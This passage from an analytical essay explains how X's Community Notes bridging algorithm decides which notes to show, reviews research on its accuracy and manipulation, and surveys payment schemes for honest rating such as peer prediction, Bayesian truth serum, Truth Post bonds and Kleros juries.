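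Birdwatch first showed contributors' names, but people were uneasy about having theirs attached to a correction of, say, the president's tweet, so the team made notes anonymous. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, says the team also concluded that people should judge a note by its content and sources, not its author's reputation.

A new note starts with the status Needs More Ratings and does not yet appear under the post. Other contributors rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. They can also give reasons, such as that the note is incorrect or that the post doesn't need one. A note needs at least five ratings before it can get another status, and ratings from people who have rated fewer than ten notes don't count.

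The software then computes the note intercept. If this reaches 0.40 and the note passes further checks, its status changes to Helpful. By March 2025, X was holding every such note for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings before showing it to readers, and for up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicted that the note would lose its status. The software keeps recalculating as ratings arrive, so a note can disappear and come back. The status locks after two weeks, according to X's guide, as quoted by a contributor in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024).

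### How the model finds agreement

The model predicts each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and the rater intercept is how much more or less generous one rater is than the rest. The two factors place raters and notes on a single line of viewpoints, with zero in the middle. The product of a rater's factor and a note's factor raises the predicted rating if they are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval that remains after generosity and viewpoint have explained as much as they can.

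The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, with no information about anyone's politics. It uses matrix factorisation, a method from recommender systems, which places raters close together if they judged the same notes alike. The resulting line resembles a political one. *Two Fault Lines* cites a comparison across 13 countries by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who found that the line matched independent measures of left and right.

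The software fits the model by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. *Two Fault Lines* used these weights to refit the model in 2026 and reports that they match X's open-source code. The penalties keep the model from overfitting to a few ratings. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times higher, the model attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible and only the rest to the note itself.

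Suppose μ and the rater intercept add up to 0.3 for everyone, and everyone who rates the Millbrook note calls it helpful. The model then has to explain a gap of 0.7 between the baseline of 0.3 and the rating of 1. If all the raters are at +0.5 on the line, perhaps because they usually side with the utility, any pair of numbers will do for which the note intercept plus 0.5 times the note factor equals 0.7. The penalty decides between them:

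| Note intercept | Note factor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.074 |
| 0 | 1.40 | 0.059 |
| 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.033 |

The third pair has the lowest penalty of all possible pairs, so the note intercept settles near 0.31 and the note stays hidden. More approval from raters at +0.5 would not change this.

If half of the raters are at −0.5 instead, a positive note factor would predict bad ratings from them, and a negative one would predict bad ratings from the other half. Only a factor of 0 fits both groups, so the note intercept must account for the whole gap. It reaches about 0.70, and the note appears. Both results ignore shrinkage, which pulls every estimate somewhat closer to zero when there are few ratings.

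If 90 raters at +0.5 call the note helpful and ten at −0.5 call it not helpful, the 90% approval would be enough to show the note under the old rule. In the model, a note intercept of 0.20 and a note factor of 1 predict all 100 ratings exactly, so the note stays hidden. It would also stay hidden with 50 raters on each side, because the result depends on what each side thinks of the note and hardly at all on each side's size.

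Most notes initially lean towards one side. *Two Fault Lines* found that 71% of notes fall on the same side as their author, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Rater records and later additions

Past behaviour also affects whose ratings count. Community Notes' *Contributor scores* describes a rater score and two author scores, and the calculation leaves out contributors whose scores are too low. One author score is the share of a person's notes that became Helpful minus five times the share that became Not Helpful, so one rejected note cancels out five successful ones. All these scores are based on the system's own earlier results rather than an outside check of the facts, so early mistakes could feed back into them, as in Olifer's simulation.

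*Two Fault Lines* lists several additions X has made to the basic model. There are separate models for wider populations of raters, for particular topics and for particular groups. X also added a minimum surplus of helpful ratings and filters that use the reasons raters give. A note must also have a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, a requirement the one-sided Millbrook note would fail.

Community Notes comes closest to checking whether a note is true with an addition that resembles the "surprisingly popular" rule. According to X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a note must reach a higher threshold if many raters who would normally be unlikely to mark it as incorrect do so. Unlike that rule, this check uses the model's estimates of how raters will behave, not raters' own predictions.

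The model that delays notes is a logistic regression whose inputs include how widely the note's supporters are spread along the line, whether ratings arrived in a burst, and how raters treated other notes on the same post. X tuned it to delay no more than 60% of the notes that eventually settle as Helpful. It can only postpone a note, since matrix factorisation determines the final status.

### Agreement and truth

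A note's intercept measures how much more helpful raters found it than their viewpoints and generosity would predict. An intercept of 0.40 does not mean a 40% probability that the note is true, because the number can go below 0 and the calculation uses no ground truth. An operator could ask professionals to check a sample of notes at each intercept level and use the results to convert intercepts into probabilities, much as Stinson and colleagues corrected their pooled ratings.

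A true note can have a low intercept because it is badly written, because raters think the post was a joke, or because one side dislikes what it says. If both sides share a mistake, a false note can have a high intercept. For example, if everyone in Millbrook believed the tap-water rumour, a note repeating it could reach 0.70 as easily as the tariff note.

Jay Baxter, the engineer who originally led the work on the algorithm, argues that this is rare because people who have often disagreed tend to call the same note helpful only when it is also accurate. This is plausible when each side has a motive to look for errors. But Baxter also says that on uncontroversial subjects a note can pass with a somewhat weaker source, because nobody objects. The protection against inaccurate notes is therefore weakest on claims that neither side has a reason to check, such as an unfamiliar health tip.

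The rule's effect is easier to see on divisive subjects. In the data behind *Two Fault Lines*, 27% of notes about scams were published, against 7% of notes about immigration. Coleman defends this outcome because he doubts that a correct note is worth showing to people it will not inform, and he thinks notes that seem unfair could reduce trust in the whole system. His argument makes sense if the aim is to persuade committed opponents, but it is less convincing for readers who have no view yet and might have learned something from the note.

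### Tests of accuracy

Few tests compare published notes with an independent standard of truth. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, describe the algorithm as effective at selecting accurate notes, citing a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines in the medical journal JAMA and the paper in which Twitter's own team introduced bridging. The JAMA study covers a single subject with plenty of published medical evidence, so it is a weak guide to the accuracy of notes on breaking news or political claims.

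*Birdwatch* (2022) reports a survey experiment in which Wojcik and colleagues randomly assigned people to see notes on posts. Notes selected by the algorithm did better on the main measures than the average note and crowd-based baselines. This is good evidence that the selected notes help readers, though it comes from the people who built the system. The experiment does not show how often the notes are wrong.

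*Two Fault Lines* also cites indirect evidence from a study by Solovev and Pröllochs, in which the odds of a helpful rating were 2.33 times higher for notes that linked to an outside source, while links to strongly biased sources made notes seem less helpful. Raters apparently pay attention to sources, which should favour accurate notes, although a link doesn't guarantee that the source supports the note.

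Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, tested whether notes improved when bridging replaced majority rule. They drew 80 notes at random from before the change and 80 from after it, and had ten outsiders per note rate whether it was helpful. The later notes scored 28.8 on average and the earlier ones 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). They drew the notes regardless of status, so the sample consists mostly of notes that contributors wrote but the algorithm did not publish. The outsiders also rated helpfulness, which Community Notes raters already judge.

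The system's accuracy also depends on how many good notes it rejects. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated raters and notes, so they knew which notes were helpful. The algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes, and its errors depended heavily on how biased the raters were. How far these results apply to X depends on how closely real raters resemble the simulated ones.

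### After the switch from majority rule

Bertani and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the new rule changed contributors' behaviour. Twitter switched to the rule on 28 February 2022 and told contributors in a banner on the rating page. The researchers compared 8,805 English-language notes from the eight months before the switch and the seven months after, and fitted the bridging model to both periods.

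Before the switch, contributors and notes formed two clusters on the viewpoint scale. The clusters became less distinct after the switch and kept gradually merging over the following months. Contributors' generosity and the notes' intercepts did not change significantly.

The researchers also linked pairs of contributors, positively if one usually rated the other's notes helpful and negatively if the ratings were usually unfavourable, using the same beta formula as the reputation scores described earlier. Contributors became more critical of each other, with negative links rising from 32% to 39% of the total. But they also became less partisan, as the network split less neatly into two camps that praise their own members and reject the others. An index of this split, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect split, fell from 0.74 to 0.65.

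This is the result a designer of bridging would hope for, but the study has no control group, and other things changed at the same time. The number of raters rose from 6,155 to 12,813. The clusters also became less distinct among people who rated in both periods, but the shift was smaller, which suggests that newcomers account for part of it. Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, and according to *Two Fault Lines*, notes about Ukraine divide raters much less along the main line than notes about elections do. A change of subject could therefore have produced some of the convergence, but Bertani and colleagues did not compare topics.

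One suggested explanation for the increase in negative ratings is Rating Impact, since it is easier to spot a flaw in a note than to confirm that its sources support it. The timing doesn't fit well, because Twitter introduced Rating Impact in September 2022, the last month of the study.

### Notes that disappear

Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 notes written between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 43,782 (10%) appeared under a post at some point, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later disappeared after losing the status required for display. Compared with notes on other posts, the odds of disappearing were about 17% higher for notes on health posts, 18% higher for notes on political posts and 31% lower for notes on science posts. Notes on posts by verified users, accounts with many followers and left-leaning authors were also more likely to disappear.

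To see why, the researchers counted ratings in 15-minute intervals for the four hours before and after each note appeared. Publication immediately increased the number of ratings by 39%. The increase was 90% for notes that later disappeared and 17% for those that stayed. Most of the new ratings were favourable.

The new ratings also depended on who gave them. The researchers fitted their own model, with 200 factors per person, to identify raters whose past ratings were similar or opposite to those of the note's author. After publication, similar raters became more favourable and opposed raters became less favourable. Only 8% of the ratings came from opposed raters, but they turned against notes that later disappeared much more strongly than against other notes. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without the opposed raters' ratings, the intercepts rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

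Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear more because of partisan or strategic rating than because of poor quality. The rerun is weak support for this, because removing opponents' objections will always raise the score in a system that requires their approval, whether or not the objections were right. The stronger evidence is that opposed raters also turned against notes that cited high-quality sources. However, the researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate personal bias from partisan disagreement or organised campaigns.

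Some notes would disappear even if every rater were fair. A note whose first few ratings are unusually favourable can reach 0.40 and then drop below it as more typical ratings arrive. X's delays are meant to catch such cases, but the data end in July 2024, so they can't show how well the March 2025 version works.

Some users organise campaigns to rate notes down. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note refuting a post that claimed Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. The note gained Helpful status after about three hours. The person behind the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note down, and it lost that status after about a day. Reporters found at least twenty other such appeals from two channels. The Telegram appeal may not have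 caused the loss, but in a simulation by Truong and colleagues, a minority of 5–20% bad raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, July 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, showed that a few coordinated accounts could also push some weak notes over the publication threshold. X has deployed mitigations.

### One line of disagreement or two

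Two people in Millbrook may vote the same way and still disagree about whether to believe the utility's published figures. A model with one factor per person puts them in the same place, so it does not count their agreement on a note as agreement between different viewpoints. X has used only one factor so far to avoid overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the data), and expects to add more as the data grow.

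*Two Fault Lines* tested whether one factor is still enough. It refitted the basic model to X's public data of June 2026, which contained 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters. To choose the number of factors, it used a smaller release from July and hid 2% of the ratings from the model. The typical error in predicting the hidden ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.377 with no factors, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second factor reduced the error by about a quarter as much as the first, and the third reduced it by almost nothing.

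A second factor might only reflect what a note is about. To rule this out, *Two Fault Lines* estimated raters' positions from eight topics, such as immigration and guns, and used them to predict ratings on two others, COVID-19 and Ukraine. On both, the second factor improved the predictions more than the first did. People evidently disagree in a second way that is consistent across topics.

It is less clear what this factor represents. *Two Fault Lines* interprets it as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine have the most extreme scores on it, while notes on immigration, the topic that most divides left from right, score near the middle. However, the factor from the eight-topic test had a correlation of only 0.26 with this one.

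The second dimension matters for publication. *Two Fault Lines* examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, and sorted them into fifths by their distance from the middle of the second dimension. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the fifth nearest the middle and 11.7% of those in the fifth furthest from it.

Adding a second factor to the model would not get those notes published, since their intercepts are low with one factor or two. X would have to change the publication rule. It could require agreement across both divides, which would publish fewer notes, or accept agreement across either one, which would publish more. The second option would publish notes that left and right both approve but that people who distrust official sources reject, and on vaccines those people may be the readers a note is meant to reach.

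### Pressure to agree

Rating Impact rewards contributors for agreeing with the eventual result. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that this teaches people in the minority to hide their views. In their model, a contributor's rating is a mixture of two things:

rating = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected result

If ρ is 0.6, a contributor who thinks a note is worthless (0) but expects it to become Helpful (1) arrives at 0.4 and would choose "somewhat helpful". The researchers assume that ρ falls as notes become more controversial. They prove that if people rate this way, the note intercepts are biased even with unlimited data, and some minority raters appear to belong to the majority.

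To look for this, they compared ratings before and after 1 October 2022, shortly after Rating Impact began. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the middle. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and the ratings predicted from their viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. The proportion of annotated posts whose first note became Helpful rose from about 6% to 20% on uncontroversial subjects, but only to 13% on controversial ones.

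These changes fit the theory, but other events in autumn 2022 make it hard to draw conclusions from them. In October Twitter began showing notes to all its American users and Elon Musk bought the company, and in November the US held midterm elections. Twitter also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about this time. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared new raters with established ones and found that the established raters had moved further, which is evidence that the arrival of new raters does not explain the whole change. However, the bridging model's errors in predicting the following week's ratings rose by 76%. Ratings should have become easier to predict if more people were simply rating as they expected the majority to.

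Bertani and colleagues observed a similar drift towards the middle after the February 2022 change and took it as a sign of reduced partisanship. But the factors can't distinguish a rater who has become more open-minded from one who has learned to go along with the result, because both would give the same ratings.

Bridging should limit the pressure to rate dishonestly. Rating Impact counts only notes that end up Helpful or Not Helpful, and a note that splits the two sides usually ends up as neither, so raters seldom lose points by voting with their own side on it. A contributor who wants a higher score therefore has more reason to skip controversial notes and rate notes about scams than to lie about the controversial ones. The shift in what minority raters chose to rate fits this explanation well.

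Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how predictable they are and not by whether they agree with the result. Their method has two stages:

1. Fit the usual model, and record how far each of a person's ratings is from its prediction.
2. Average the squares of these errors for each person, give the person a weight of 1 divided by that average, and fit the model again with the weights.

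A rater whose ratings are typically 0.1 away from the prediction gets a weight of 100, and one whose ratings are typically 0.3 away gets a weight of 11. The prediction already accounts for viewpoint, so a rater who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep a high weight.

The researchers tested this on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, predicting each week's ratings from earlier data. The median error was 28% lower than with the ordinary model, but the mean error was only 5.7% lower because the large errors, which dominate the mean, mostly remained.

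Better prediction of ratings doesn't necessarily mean better notes. A partisan who approves everything from one side and rejects everything from the other is very predictable, so they would get a high weight, while a careful rater who checks each note's sources may be less predictable. The weights also do not directly discourage conformity, because a rater who always sides with the eventual consensus is predictable too. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that their weights give the most precise estimates of any weights in the same model, but the proof assumes that everyone already rates honestly.

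## Stakes, juries and markets as incentives for accuracy

Better weights can reduce the influence of careless or partisan raters, but they don't give anybody a reason to check a source. Most rating systems pay nothing, so someone who spends half an hour finding Millbrook's water tariffs does all the work, while every reader of the rating benefits. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, starts from this problem and reviews more than 25 ways of paying for honest answers. A rater who cares only about money will not make an unpaid effort. Partisans are a separate problem because they care which rating the post gets. An opponent of the utility may rate the post true whatever the tariffs show, and a payment would have to be worth more to that person than winning the argument to change the rating.

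Designers have proposed three financial incentives for accuracy. Raters can earn money by matching other raters, challengers can win money that an author has put at risk, and traders can bet on whether a claim is true.

### Paying for the right answer

Stakes, juries and markets are substitutes for paying raters directly for being right, which requires somebody to find out the answer. Where that is possible, an operator can use a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people expect to earn the most by stating the probability they believe. One such rule pays each rater 1 − (p − outcome)², whatever the other raters do, where p is the rater's stated probability that the claim is true and the outcome is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A rater who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true expects to earn 0.79 by answering 0.7, 0.75 by answering 0.5 and 0.70 by answering 1.

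The operator doesn't need to check every claim. Lehmann points out that the incentive remains as long as there is some chance of a check. If professionals check one claim in 20, chosen at random, and the operator pays 20 times as much for each checked claim, the expected payment is the same as if every claim were checked.

Paying for effort is expensive, though. Suppose the rule pays up to $20 per claim. A rater who answers 0.5 without looking anything up earns $15, and one who finds the tariffs and answers correctly earns $20, so half an hour of research earns only $5 more. The operator could subtract $15 from every payment so that an answer of 0.5 earns nothing. But a rater who was certain and wrong would then owe $15, and the operator would need a deposit to collect it. This is one reason so many of these designs ask people to stake money before they take part.

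### Paying raters for agreement

If nobody knows the answer, the operator can compare raters with each other. The simplest method is to reward two people when they give the same answer. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game in which two strangers labelled the same image and scored when their labels matched. Lehmann illustrates the weakness with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species should still type "lynx", since the other player probably won't know which species it is, so the method collects common knowledge and discourages people from adding to it.

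*Prediction markets and a reputation system in place of editorial review*, a proposal on a forum for Ethereum researchers, would apply the same principle to news. A reporter stakes money on an article and publishes it without an editor. Reviewers also put up a stake and list their areas of expertise, and the system picks some of them at random to score the article against written guidelines. They don't know who else is scoring it, and they lose some of their stake if they don't submit a score. The reporter's pay depends on the average score, and each reviewer's pay depends on how close their score is to that average.

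Suppose nine in ten articles on the platform are accurate. Four reviewers rate an article 0.9 without reading it, and a fifth investigates, finds it false and rates it 0.1. The average is 0.74, which is 0.16 away from the lazy reviewers' ratings and 0.64 away from the careful reviewer's, so the only person who did the work loses the most. To address this, the proposal suggests giving each reviewer few articles, which would encourage care but would not change who gets paid.

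The strongest objection on the forum was that the design is "incentivizing everyone to have the same opinion, not the correct opinion". The author answered that reviewers who can't communicate will converge on the truth because it is the obvious answer to agree on. This is reasonable for the result of a televised football match, but for a disputed event a reviewer does better by guessing what the others have probably heard. One participant gave the example of the Tiananmen Square massacre, where the verdict would depend on which country's media the reviewers followed. Selecting reviewers who know the subject helps only if their shared belief is correct. Nobody has tested the design.

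### Peer prediction

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published peer prediction, a method that pays each rater for how well their report predicts another rater's. Suppose half of all claims are true and raters who check a claim reach the right verdict 80% of the time. A rater who finds a claim true should expect the next rater to agree with probability 0.68 (0.8² + 0.2²). The operator therefore treats a report of "true" as a forecast of 0.68 that the next rater will say "true", treats "false" as a forecast of 0.32, and pays the rater using the squared rule above.

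If everyone else is honest, an honest report earns 0.78 on average and a dishonest one 0.65. Honesty is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by departing from it alone. But it is also an equilibrium for all raters to say "true" every time, and each then earns 0.90 without having to read anything. The operator must also know in advance how often claims are true and how reliable raters are, which is unlikely for news.

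In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested which equilibrium people choose. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk to play a Halloween game. Three or four players each received a sweet from the same house, then told a clown which of two kinds they had. The proportions of the two kinds depended on the type of house. The clown paid the players according to how their claims compared. Under one payment rule they describe, honest players would earn an average of $0.91 a round, while players who all named the same sweet would earn $1.20 or $1.50, depending on which sweet they named.

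Players met the same partners for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Where collusion paid more than honesty, most of them learned to name the same sweet whatever they had received. Under other payment rules, uniform answers earned less than honest ones or were no longer an equilibrium. These rules stopped players from settling on a uniform answer but didn't make them honest. Most people who played without peer prediction told the truth consistently.

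Payment therefore made the reports worse, though the game was unusually easy to exploit. Players learned the truth without effort, so payment could not encourage them to try harder, and they had many rounds in which to coordinate. News raters who met different partners each time would find it harder to collude, and some would do no research without pay.

Later designs don't reward raters for giving every claim the same answer. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed having each rater judge several claims, so that payment can depend on how much more often two raters agree on the same claim than on different ones. With the figures above, honest raters agree 68% of the time on the same claim and 50% of the time on different claims, so they earn 0.18. Raters who always say "true" agree 100% of the time on both and earn nothing. But if all raters judge by the publisher's name and consider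 half the outlets reliable, they always agree on the same claim and agree half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.50. The rule discourages random and uniform answers, but raters can still profit from any easy clue that others also use.

A test by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews, suggests a more promising arrangement. They gave 1,284 people ten forecasting questions. One group received a flat fee, a second earned more for forecasts close to what happened, and a third earned more for matching a separate team of forecasters with excellent records. The second and third groups were significantly more accurate than the first, with no significant difference between them. The expert team was itself paid for accuracy, so its forecasts served as a proxy for the truth, and the participants were not just matching one another. A news platform could use fact-checkers as the reference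 team, but this would bring back the professionals whose work the crowd was supposed to take over.

### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, whose later "surprisingly popular" rule chooses an answer by comparing actual with predicted support, first used that comparison to set payments. His Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks raters for their own answer and for the share of people they expect to give each answer. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, write a rater's score as:

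score = ln(x / y) + α × Σ xⱼ ln(Pⱼ / xⱼ)

In the first part, x is the share of people who gave the rater's answer and y is the geometric mean of the shares that the crowd predicted for it. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than predicted. The second part compares the rater's prediction Pⱼ with the actual share xⱼ for every possible answer j, and its maximum is zero, for a perfect prediction. The number α sets how much predictions matter.

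The rumour about Millbrook's tap water shows how this works. The 65% of raters who believe it expect 90% of people to say "true", and the 35% who know about the mix-up expect 80%. The geometric mean of the predictions is 0.864 for "true" and 0.127 for "false". With α = 1, the scores are:

| Raters | Score for own answer | Score for prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the rumour, answer "true" | ln(0.65 / 0.864) = −0.28 | −0.23 | −0.51 |
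| Know about the mix-up, answer "false" | ln(0.35 / 0.127) = 1.01 | −0.06 | 0.95 |

The people who believe the rumour would have scored more by answering "false", but they could not have known this. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A believer expects more people to believe the rumour than a doubter does, and so expects "true" to be more common than the crowd predicts. When everyone reasons this way from the same starting assumptions, each person expects to score most by answering honestly.

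People can honestly report a false belief, however. The serum gives them no reason to abandon a sincere mistake except that they may lose money on it, and like the "surprisingly popular" rule, it can favour a group with an unusual false belief. It also needs a large crowd, and Lehmann notes that real participants often start from very different assumptions. They probably differ even more on contested news. Like peer prediction, the serum has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as honesty.

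In most tests, researchers did not explain the formula to participants but told them that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method because it depends on people trusting the statement. Frank and colleagues asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times in private and report the results, with one cent for every head. They also told one group that an algorithm would assess their truthfulness, and that the top third would receive 50 cents. An honest crowd would report about 50% tails. The control group reported 43%, and the group told about the algorithm reported 47%.

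In a second experiment with dice, some participants also saw the current score beside each answer. They were not significantly more honest about their rolls than those who only heard about the algorithm, so most of the benefit seems to come from being told about it.

Other tests support this. In an experiment by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings, but people who really had to give the money donated 44%. When the researchers announced that the scoring rewarded honesty, the stated figure dropped to 47%. In the test closest to news rating, Aaron Shaw and colleagues found that the announcement made lay people's judgments of content quality more accurate than direct payment for accuracy did.

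Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these methods is sparse and generally weak, and that nobody should yet adopt them in science, policy or business. The announcement seems to improve honesty slightly, but it might stop working on a permanent platform, where raters could compare their payments with what they were promised.

### Truth Post and the challenger's gamble

Truth Post puts the author's money at risk as well. Tunçer, in *Decentralized Curation*, describes the design, which runs on a blockchain and has no editor:

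1. An author publishes an article and locks up a bond. The article appears immediately.
2. Anyone can challenge a particular statement in it. The challenger deposits a counter-stake of a quarter of the bond (or a set minimum, if that is higher), and pays a tax proportional to the bond and the jury's fee.
3. An outside jury decides whether the challenge succeeds. The losing side may be able to appeal, depending on the jury system's rules.
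4. If the challenge succeeds, the system marks the whole article "debunked". The challenger receives the author's bond and gets the counter-stake back.
5. If it fails, the author keeps the bond. The author and a fund that pays curators divide the counter-stake.

A challenger can also dispute an article for being unfalsifiable, off topic or in breach of the rules on evidence. The tax and the jury's fee are not refunded, whoever wins.

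With a $100 bond, a $25 counter-stake and $15 in tax and fees, a successful challenger gains $100 − $15 = $85 and an unsuccessful one loses $25 + $15 = $40. If p is the chance of winning, the challenge breaks even when 85p = 40(1 − p), which gives p = 40/125, or 32%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher than that should expect to profit.

Small bonds are much less attractive to challengers. Suppose the bond is $20 and the counter-stake $5, but costs are still $15 because the jurors want the same fee. The challenger would gain $5 or lose $20, and so needs an 80% chance of winning to break even. A local story with a small bond could therefore stay unchallenged even if many readers doubted it.

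Truth Post publishes a "confidence" figure rather than a probability. The figure multiplies the bond by the time it has been at risk, so $100 for 30 days counts the same as $3,000 for one day. Tunçer warns that it doesn't measure truth. A high figure means that money was available to anyone who could refute the article, which is evidence of the article's accuracy only if people were looking for errors.

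How large a bond deters a liar depends on the same thing. In Tunçer's model, five jurors who are each right 80% of the time reach the correct majority verdict about 94% of the time. The bond that makes a false article unprofitable is:

bond = value of the falsehood to its author × (1 − dJ) / (dJ)

Here d is the share of false articles that somebody challenges and J is the jury's accuracy, 0.94.

| False articles that somebody challenges | False articles that survive | Bond needed per $1,000 the falsehood is worth |
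|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | about $20,000 |
| 10% | 91% | $9,600 |
| 35% | 67% | $2,000 |
| 50% | 53% | $1,100 |
| 80% | 25% | $300 |

Challengers also have to find the false articles. With the $100 bond, challenging a false article earns about $78 on average, allowing for jury mistakes. If 5% of articles are false and a reader recognises half of the false ones, examining a random article earns less than $2 on average. That pays for a couple of minutes' work, far less than a fact-check takes. If challengers give up, false articles can become more common until searching is worthwhile again. Tunçer calls the challenger's decision to take part the most fragile condition in the system, although journalists and activists might search for reasons other than money.

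In simulations where 35% of false articles were challenged, a rich attacker who published 50 of them lost money overall, even though 67% survived. Tunçer acknowledges that none of the parameters comes from data on real users. The model also treats jurors' errors as independent, so jurors who read the same misleading report would be right less than 94% of the time.

In a separate part of the design, randomly drawn curators score how relevant each article is to its topic. They stake money and lose some of it if their scores are too far from the group's average, so they again have an incentive to match others rather than score accurately. In simulations with 15-seat committees, the scores became noticeably worse once about 15–20% of curators colluded. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error rose from 0.081 to 0.104 with 15% colluding and to 0.137 with 30%. This threshold applies to relevance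 scores, not to the juries that decide whether a statement is false.

The only evidence from real use comes from the 2023 launch, which included bonds, challenges and juries but not the curators. By 9 April 2026, the contract had recorded 16 external transactions, including five new articles and six steps to withdraw them. Nobody had filed a challenge. Tunçer calls the launch an "unsuccessful bootstrap" and says the activity was too sparse to identify a single cause. The launch showed that the software could run, but did not test the jury or the challenger's incentive.

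### Paying jurors to agree

Truth Post sent its disputes to Kleros, a court that runs on the Ethereum blockchain. Tunçer has worked for Kleros as an engineer. Kleros draws jurors at random from people who have staked its tokens. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, and those who vote against it can lose part of their stake. The incentive to match other people's answers therefore shifts from the raters to the jurors. A participant in the forum discussion said that someone with a minority view on a Kleros case would learn from the online debate that few others shared it and then not vote that way, so the recorded vote would hide the disagreement.

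Appeals to larger juries are the usual protection. A juror who expects an appeal has a reason to ask what a bigger and better-informed group would decide. But if most people share the same mistake, the larger jury will share it too.

Bribery is another risk, and the bribe may cost nothing. William George and Clément Lesaege analysed one such scheme, the p + ε attack, in 2021. For example, jurors might earn $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises $11 to anyone who votes "false" and is outvoted. Voting "false" then earns $10 if "false" wins and $11 if it loses, while voting "true" earns nothing if "false" wins and $10 if it loses. "False" pays more in either case, so if all the jurors follow their financial interest, "false" wins and the briber pays nobody. The attack works only if jurors believe the promise and care only about this payment.

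### SocialTrustr and Civil

*SOCIALTRUSTR* (Arto, Sciullo and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep wealth from deciding whether a post is judged true. Users buy a badge with tokens, which makes fake accounts more expensive, and stake tokens to share or judge a post. During a 24-hour vote, they mark the post true or false and state their confidence. Each vote's weight is the voter's confidence times their reliability, a reputation score that starts at 50 out of 100, and does not increase with the number of tokens they own. The side with the larger total weight wins.

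The system then measures entropy, which here means how evenly the votes divide between true, false and neutral. It is 0 when everyone agrees with full confidence and 1 when the three are equal. The more divided the vote, the less anyone's reliability changes:

- voters on the losing side lose reliability × confidence × (1 − entropy)
- voters on the winning side gain (100 − reliability) × confidence × (1 − entropy) / 2.5

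If four fully confident newcomers vote "true" and one votes "false", the entropy is 0.46. The dissenter's reliability falls from 50 to about 23, and the others rise to about 61. If the vote had been three to two, each dissenter would have lost only 19 points. The penalty is smaller when opinion is split, which suits contested news, and largest for a lone dissenter. The lone dissenter also forfeits the whole token stake to the majority. These penalties fall on the best rater if the dissenter was the only one who looked up the tariffs.

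Arto and colleagues tested the rules with ten simulated users over 200 rounds. The users voted at random, 70% "true" and 30% "false", regardless of whether a post was true. Their reliability scores still rose, and two users who had fallen behind halfway through finished above 80. The simulation shows how tokens and scores move, and that no user came to dominate. It can't support the researchers' conclusion that the system promotes honesty, because no simulated user was honest or dishonest. The researchers also built a working prototype of the functions in a mobile chat application, but left collecting data from real users to future work.

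Civil, an American start-up, ran a token-curated registry, a list whose members token holders choose. An applicant puts down a deposit, and anyone can challenge the application by matching the deposit. The token holders then vote, and the winning side shares the loser's deposit. In theory, holders will vote carefully because a good list makes their tokens more valuable.

Civil used this structure to decide which newsrooms belonged on its platform. Newsrooms deposited Civil's tokens and promised to follow its code of journalistic ethics, and a council of experts could hear appeals. The registry assessed publishers rather than individual stories. Civil's first token sale, in 2018, raised far less than its $8 million minimum. The registry opened in 2019 after a second attempt at a sale, but demand for the token was too weak to support the project, which depended on money from the Ethereum company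 ConsenSys. Civil closed in 2020. The registry was used in practice, but the project mostly tested whether people would buy a token to govern journalism.

Ito and Tanaka's *Token-Curated Registry with Citation Graph* (2019) proposed paying a registry's voters by Dasgupta and Ghosh's method instead of for simple agreement. This would remove the reward for giving the same answer to every question, but not the reward for relying on the same superficial clues as other voters.

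### Voluntary guarantees

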